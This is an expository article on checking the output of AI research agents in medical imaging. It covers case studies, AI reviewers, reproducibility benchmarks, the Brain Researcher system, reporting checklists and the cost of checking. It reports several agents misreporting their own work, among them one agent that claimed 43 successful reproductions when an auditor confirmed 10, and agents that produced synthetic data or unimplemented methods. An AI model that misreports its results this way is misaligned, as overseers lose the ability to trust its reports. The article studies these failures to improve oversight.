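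This result took ten runs, during which the researchers kept correcting the instructions and the data. In earlier runs, OpenScientist read empty cells as zeros, so it counted people without a scan result as free of amyloid. It also treated duplicate records as different people and used a threshold from the literature instead of the study's own. It applied its conclusions to the whole study population, although the data covered only a subset. A reader could not have spotted that overstatement from the report without knowing where the data came from.

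Another case study used gene activity in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers gave OpenScientist a real dataset and a copy with the disease stages shuffled, without telling it about the shuffling. It found 6,653 differences in gene activity between stages in the real data and 582 in the shuffled data. It detected the weaker signal in the second dataset but not the cause, and suggested processing the data differently to recover the signal. With proper correction for multiple testing, it should have found almost no differences in the shuffled data.

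The preprint overstates this result. Its results section reports that the real data supported three hypotheses and the shuffled data supported none, but its discussion says that some hypotheses kept statistical support after the shuffling. The discussion also says that the shuffled data replicated one finding, about which stage of the disease brings the largest change. Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), a summary of the journal version, more cautiously describes the signal in the shuffled data as "attenuated".

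The preprint accounts for all 93 of its runs, which most papers on research agents don't do. Five runs failed and 22 only searched the literature. The other 66 covered 29 topics. Seven of those topics became case studies, mainly because the users were engaged and experts had finished evaluating the results. The preprint doesn't give an error rate for the 22 topics that didn't become case studies.

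The journal version has stronger evidence. According to Frontier, it includes a preplanned, blinded comparison in which OpenScientist agreed with an independent human analysis of protein data. Blinding and advance planning make it harder for researchers to adjust the instructions until the agent gives the expected answer, which they could have done with the Alzheimer's data.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the agent often chose sound methods but made mistakes about which patients to include or how to count them. Wu, Fu and colleagues evaluated every run as the agent produced it, whereas Roberts and colleagues reran the Alzheimer's analysis until they had fixed the errors they found. OpenScientist shows how well an agent can do when experts know the data and check its work. The eye study is a better guide to what someone would get from a first attempt.

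### AI reviewers

Checking code line by line takes so long that many teams have a language model review the papers instead. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine learning research problems, notes that end-to-end systems such as The AI Scientist rely largely on subjective reviews to measure their success.

Chen and colleagues compared their AI judge, which averages the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ten experienced human reviewers, two per paper. The AI judge's scores differed from a reviewer's by about as much as two reviewers' scores differed from each other, with no significant difference on any of five criteria. For soundness, the AI judge averaged 3.73 out of 10 and the reviewers averaged 4.42. The AI judge may have scored lower because it also had the code, while the reviewers mostly read the papers.

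This is weaker support for AI reviewers than it seems. Reviewers of the same paper often disagree widely, so this is an easy standard to meet, and a test on a few dozen papers could easily miss a real difference. The two language models also disagreed sharply with each other, which the averages hide. The table shows their overall scores for the two research systems, averaged over ten papers each.

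| System | Gemini | Claude | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 4.25 |
| MLR-Agent, the team's own system | 2.20 | 5.70 | 3.95 |

The two systems appear similar in quality on average, but each language model strongly preferred a different one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run MLR-Agent's experiments, so it may have favoured its own work, though ten papers per system are too few to establish this.

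AI reviewers can also fail to tell good work from bad. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 201 research proposals written by OpenAI's o4-mini, it gave each an overall score of 8. Gemini's scores for the same proposals varied more.

Good writing is a poor guide to whether the results are real. MLR-Agent's papers scored 7.40 to 7.75 for clarity but only 3.35 to 4.05 for soundness, depending on the language model that wrote them. A reviewer who sees only a polished summary, as most reviewers of Camyla's papers did, may mistake clear writing for sound research.

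An AI reviewer that is given the code is more useful, especially for finding synthetic data and methods the agent never implemented. But it raises false alarms, as in the tests by Luo and colleagues. None of these studies tested whether an AI reviewer would detect an error as small as the inequality that removed 184 eyes.

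## Reproducing and checking a result before believing it

Other people can test a published result by rerunning the original code on the original data, reimplementing the method from its description, or repeating the study on new patients. A successful rerun shows that the code produces the reported number. A successful reimplementation shows that the description is complete and that the number doesn't depend on a bug in one program. Only a study on new patients can show that the finding holds outside the original dataset. A study whose data split leaks test information into training will pass a rerun, and it may pass a reimplementation if the second team uses the same split.

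### Why a rerun can give a different number

Even with the same random seed, a rerun can give a different score. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and their order can change from run to run. Because the processor rounds after each addition, the order affects the sum. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The differences in training are usually far smaller, but every training step builds on the one before, so the differences between two runs can grow. Software can often force a fixed order, though this makes training somewhat slower.

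A new version of a library may resample images differently or fail to install. If the authors haven't published which patients were in each part of the split, a rerun needs a new split. If they haven't published the trained weights, the model has to be trained again, which brings in all the other sources of variation.

The published code may also differ from the code that produced the results. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, note that segmentation papers sometimes raise a benchmark score by combining several networks or averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image. Those papers may barely mention these steps, and their public code may omit them.

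### How often papers can be reproduced

The best figures for medical imaging come from *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (Simkó, Garpebring and colleagues, 2022), which covers all 316 full papers from the MIDL conference between 2018 and 2022. The team called a paper repeatable if it used public training data, listed exact software versions and came with training code, and only 22% met all three criteria. They didn't run any of the code, so the share of papers whose numbers would come out the same is unknown.

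The share of papers with a code repository rose from 30% to 74% over those years, but the quality of the code did not improve. The share of repositories with a trained model fell from 29% to 22%, and 13 repositories were empty or had broken links. In general machine learning, Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the leading conferences they studied.

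The usual reference on reimplementation is an experiment by Edward Raff, who tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the authors' code. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Rerunning published code doesn't always work better. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study that reproduced only two of eight language-processing papers, although all had open code and data. The two studies defined success differently, so their rates aren't comparable.

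Agents often fail to reproduce published results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the monitoring system ReclAIm, tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Agents had to reproduce one preselected result from each paper within a set tolerance. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights. Without the weights, the best rate was 27%, and without the code it was 15%. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so stronger agents might do better.

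The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Some of those misses may be due to random seeds or hardware, but Salunkhe and colleagues couldn't tell because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers.

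Newer models also struggle to meet a strict standard. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. The best agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, earned more than 90% of the points, the threshold for full reproduction, on 13 tasks (14%). Agents averaged about 62% of the points both for building the model and for running it, but 43% for showing that the results supported the paper's claim.

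There seems to be no comparable rate for medical imaging papers, because Medical AI Scientist's 91% success rate didn't require the scores to match the published ones.

### Brain Researcher

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a set of tools and rules for agents that analyse brain scans. It tries to build checking into the analysis itself. The researcher states the question, the acceptable analyses, the checks that the result must pass and how far any conclusion may reach. The system can store this plan on a "commitment card" with a hash, a short code computed from the text. A reader can detect any later change to the plan because it would produce a different hash.

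The software tests each proposed step against rules before running it, and reviews the results afterwards. Serious violations, such as choosing a model by its test score, block the result. Lesser ones, such as a missing random seed, produce a warning. The supplement also describes candidate rules that the software doesn't yet enforce.

Many choices in brain imaging have several defensible options. Brain Researcher can therefore run a multiverse analysis, which repeats the study under many combinations of these options and reports how the result changes. The review then gives each claim one of six labels.

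| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accepted | Holds under most acceptable analyses, no single reasonable choice reverses it, and it passes the required checks |
| Qualified | Holds only under named conditions |
| Revised | Failed a check, so the researchers changed the plan and tested again |
| Blocked | The design or sample is too weak to confirm it |
| Rejected | Failed the test that applied to it |
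| Deferred | Passed internally but awaits a further test, such as replication elsewhere |

One study of 182 people with schizophrenia and 181 without tested the hypothesis that the two groups differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Of 24 relevant combinations of analysis choices, 12 supported it. Every analysis that used either of two simple correlation measures supported the hypothesis, and none that used the other two measures did. The result was labeled "qualified". An agent that tried only one measure would have found either clear support or none.

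In the same study, the automated review missed an error that a person found by reading the code and the outputs. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent had taken over and counted every significant result as support, even when the difference ran in the wrong direction, so support appeared nearly universal. Chen and colleagues then added a check for the direction of the difference.

The team later tested the review on 60 known cases, and it accepted none of the 16 invalid ones. With so few invalid cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 19%. The team also assembled the cases after adding the new check, so the test is weak evidence of how well the review catches errors nobody has thought of.

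A label can also leave out a condition. An example card from an earlier version of the system labels a claim about predicting behaviour from brain connectivity "accepted", even though it failed one of the checks because the correlation fell from 0.190 to 0.105 after adjustment for demographics and IQ. The failure is recorded on the card, but someone who read only the label would miss it.

### Choosing the right tool and citing the right evidence

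Chen and colleagues tested how well seven language models chose tools with and without Brain Researcher. Each model received 60 requests for an analysis, and its first action counted as correct if it chose the right kind of analysis with all the required capabilities. Accuracy rose from 23.3% without Brain Researcher to 93.6% with it, and every model improved.

Much of this gain probably comes from giving the models a catalogue of suitable tools, which they lacked in the comparison. The developers also helped write the reference answers, whose wording may resemble the catalogue's. The measure covers only the first action, so an agent can score 100% and still run the analysis badly.

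Verified grounding measures whether evidence supports a model's claims. The models answered 50 open questions and listed their claims with sources. A claim counted as verified if at least two of three AI judges could find the source and agreed that it fully supported the claim. The verified grounding rate rose from 4.6% to 22.0%.

The 22% is low partly because it counts claims without any source. With Brain Researcher, only 814 of 1,673 claims cited a source, and about 45% of those passed. Most of the failures cited a real document that was about something else or supported only part of the claim. The judges found almost no invented references. Brain Researcher makes agents much better at finding a suitable tool, but readers still have to open the sources to check that they support the claims.

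### Eight checks, cheapest first

The table applies to any of the three imaging tasks, and the costs are rough estimates.

| Check | Cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| View scans with the masks or warped images laid over them | Up to an hour of a person's time | Flipped, shifted or empty masks; warps that miss the organ | Leakage, weak baselines, wrong displacements inside a uniform organ |
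| Compare patient numbers across the split | Minutes, if the dataset has them | The same patient in training and test data | Duplicates under different numbers; shortcuts |
| Reproduce a known baseline score | One training run | Undertrained baselines, faulty preprocessing or scoring | Bugs in the new method; leakage that the published score shares |
| Train on shuffled labels | One training run | Networks that recognise patients | Shortcuts, wrong labels, unequal tuning |
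| Compare the code with the stated method | Hours of an expert's time | Missing modules, undisclosed extras | Faulty data, lucky results |
| Rerun both methods with new seeds | About ten training runs | Luck with the seed | Luck with the patients; any fault that every run repeats |
| Open locked test data once | Little computing, but nobody can repeat it | Overfitting to the validation data | Shortcuts that all patients at the hospital share |
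| Test at another hospital | Often months | Dependence on one hospital's scanners or patients | Problems at a third hospital; label errors common to both |

Comparing patient IDs across the splits comes before training, because training on a leaky split is pointless. A baseline score far above the published one is as suspicious as one far below it.

Shuffling the labels should reduce classification accuracy to chance. In segmentation, the researcher swaps whole masks between patients. The network can still learn where an organ usually lies, so its score should fall to that of a fixed average mask, not to zero. All images of one patient must receive the same swapped label, or the test can't detect whether the network recognises the patient. Shuffling doesn't reveal a shortcut, because it also breaks the link between the shortcut and the diagnosis. Registration often has no labels to shuffle,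 but the researcher can catch some errors by testing whether the method recovers a made-up displacement and by checking the Jacobian for folds.

### A claimed gain of 1.2 Dice points

As an invented example, suppose an agent reports that adding an attention module raises the Dice score for liver tumours on CT from 0.700 to 0.712. The agent trained 20 versions of the new network and one U-Net, then compared the best version with the U-Net on 40 validation patients. Data from another 60 patients at the same hospital are still held out.

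The overlays show that two validation masks are upside down. Both networks had scored almost zero on them. With the masks corrected, both averages rise by about 3.5 points and the gap between them stays at 1.2 points. The patient IDs show that three of the 40 validation patients also have an earlier scan in the training data. Excluding those three patients reduces the gap to 1.0.

A researcher runs the agent's U-Net code on a public kidney tumour dataset where nnU-Net is known to score 0.860. The agent's U-Net scores 0.82 because the agent had stopped training after 100 epochs instead of 1,000. When both networks train on the liver scans for the full 1,000 epochs, the gap between them falls to 0.8.

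Training on swapped masks gives a Dice of 0.02, no better than a fixed average mask, so there is no sign of further leakage. However, reading the code shows that it uses attention at only one level of the network, while the paper describes it at four. The score is real, but it comes from a simpler network than the paper describes.

The researcher then trains each network with five seeds. The average gap is 0.7 points, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4. The 95% margin of error is:

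2.31 × 0.4 × √(2/5) = 0.58 points

The new network does seem slightly better on these validation patients. But the agent chose it from 20 versions based on its score on the same patients, so the measured gap may still be larger than the true difference.

On the 60 locked patients, the gap is 0.5 points. It varies between patients with a standard deviation of 4 points, so the margin is 2 × 4 / √60, or about 1.0. The new network could be anywhere from 0.5 points worse to 1.5 points better. Brain Researcher would label the claim "blocked" because the sample is too small to confirm it. At another hospital with 250 patients, the gap is 0.1 with a margin of 0.5. That rules out a gain of 1.2 points there, so the claim that the network gains 1.2 points in general would be "rejected".

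### What the paper has to report

Most of these problems would be easier to spot in a paper that followed CLAIM, the main reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, present the current 44-item version, which 72 experts agreed on through two rounds of surveys. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each item and are encouraged to give the page where the information appears.

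Several items bear directly on the liver example:

- whether the split keeps patients apart or only images (item 20)
- how long training ran, which settings varied and how the authors searched for them (item 25)
- how they chose the final model (item 26)
- how uncertain the scores are (item 29)
- whether they tested on outside data (item 33)
- which cases the model got wrong (item 39)

The CLAIM checklist has no explicit item for the number of models the agent tried and discarded, so a paper on an automated study should add that number. CLAIM also discourages the word "validation", because doctors may take it to mean proof that a model works. It recommends "tuning" for choices made during development, and "internal testing" and "external testing" for the evaluation that follows.

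Under CLAIM, authors should explain how their metrics fit the clinical problem, and Metrics Reloaded helps them choose those metrics. Maier-Hein and colleagues built it with input from more than 70 experts. The user first describes the problem in a "fingerprint" that covers, for example, how small the structures are, whether some images contain none and whether exact boundaries matter. The framework then uses the fingerprint to identify suitable metrics and their pitfalls. For the liver tumours, it would normally pair Dice with a boundary measure, and the authors would have to state how they score patients without a tumour. Metrics Reloaded covers classification, detection and segmentation, but not registration.

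A completed checklist doesn't make a study sound. In *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of dental imaging studies, the papers met 73.3% of the CLAIM items on average, but none had tested its model on outside data. The 325 studies scored in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours* earned 98% of the points for the title and abstract but only about half for the methods, where reporting matters most. Tejani and colleagues did not design CLAIM as a scoring system, and an agent could write fluent answers to all 44 items without having done the work it describes.

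### The cost of checking

In the liver example, checking the result costs more than the experiment did. A full nnU-Net run takes about nine hours on one graphics processor and costs $18 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. The agent's 21 short runs would have cost about $40. The checks need 11 full runs (ten for the seeds and one for the swapped masks), which would cost about $200.

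The larger expense is people's time. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs one working day to view the scans, read the code and review the statistics for one paper, that adds $800. At that pace, one person would need eight weeks to check Camyla's 40 papers, twice as long as Camyla reportedly took to produce them.

For a quicker check, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their training logs, saved predictions and scoring code, so that reviewers could recompute the scores without the trained network. Five experienced reviewers took about five minutes on average with a short scoring script and 45 to 60 minutes with a long one. This would suit hospitals that can't release their software, although the reviewer still needs the reference masks. The check catches scoring mistakes, but not leakage or forged predictions.

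A full reproduction takes much longer to set up. Wu, Tu and colleagues needed about ten hours of doctoral-level work per task to choose a claim, build a reference solution and write the scoring rules. Journal reviewers, who are usually unpaid, can't be expected to do that for every paper. The researchers who run the agent are better placed to do the early checks and should publish the results with the paper, but somebody else should hold the locked test data.

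### Whether agents should do the checking

The main argument for using agents is that they are cheap. An attempt to reproduce a paper in *RECLAIM* cost $12.21 on average. An AI auditor then graded each attempt within minutes by reading the logs, tracing each number to the run that produced it and, where necessary, recomputing scores from the saved files. Three people split the same 396 runs between them and graded them without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor agreed with them fairly well on which runs had succeeded, with an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

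That auditor was separate from the agents it graded, which matters because agents are poor judges of their own work. One of the four agents claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 10 of its runs. The strongest agent undercounted, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. AMID's reviewer is separate from the workers for the same reason.

In *PAPERBENCHX*, software deletes the agent's own results, reruns the submitted code in a clean environment without internet access, and scores only what that run produces. This prevents made-up numbers and saved results from being scored, but it does not catch errors in the code.

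Agents also contradict each other. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a 2026 challenge in which participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the ICML conference. The agents fully reproduced 266 papers, about 12%, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242. Older agents were even worse at this kind of judgement. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), the best agent correctly assessed whether social science papers were reproducible 36.6% of the time.

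An agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against it. Suppose 80% of papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and mistakenly reports reproducing 5% of the others. After a success, the chance that the paper is sound rises from 80% to 97%. After a failure, it falls only to 71%. An agent is useful for confirming results cheaply, but a person has to investigate its failures before anyone calls a paper wrong.

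Errors that the checker shares with the author are harder to catch. A reviewer built on the same language model as the author might well have accepted the code that left 184 eyes out of the Moorfields analysis. Using a different model should help, but no one seems to have measured how much in medical imaging.

Ordinary scripts are better than agents for checks with an exact answer, such as comparing patient numbers or recomputing Dice. Agents are most useful for repeating runs and for comparing long programs with their descriptions, where a person can verify what they report. A person should still look at the overlays, because current agents read CT and MRI scans poorly. A person should also decide when to open the test data.
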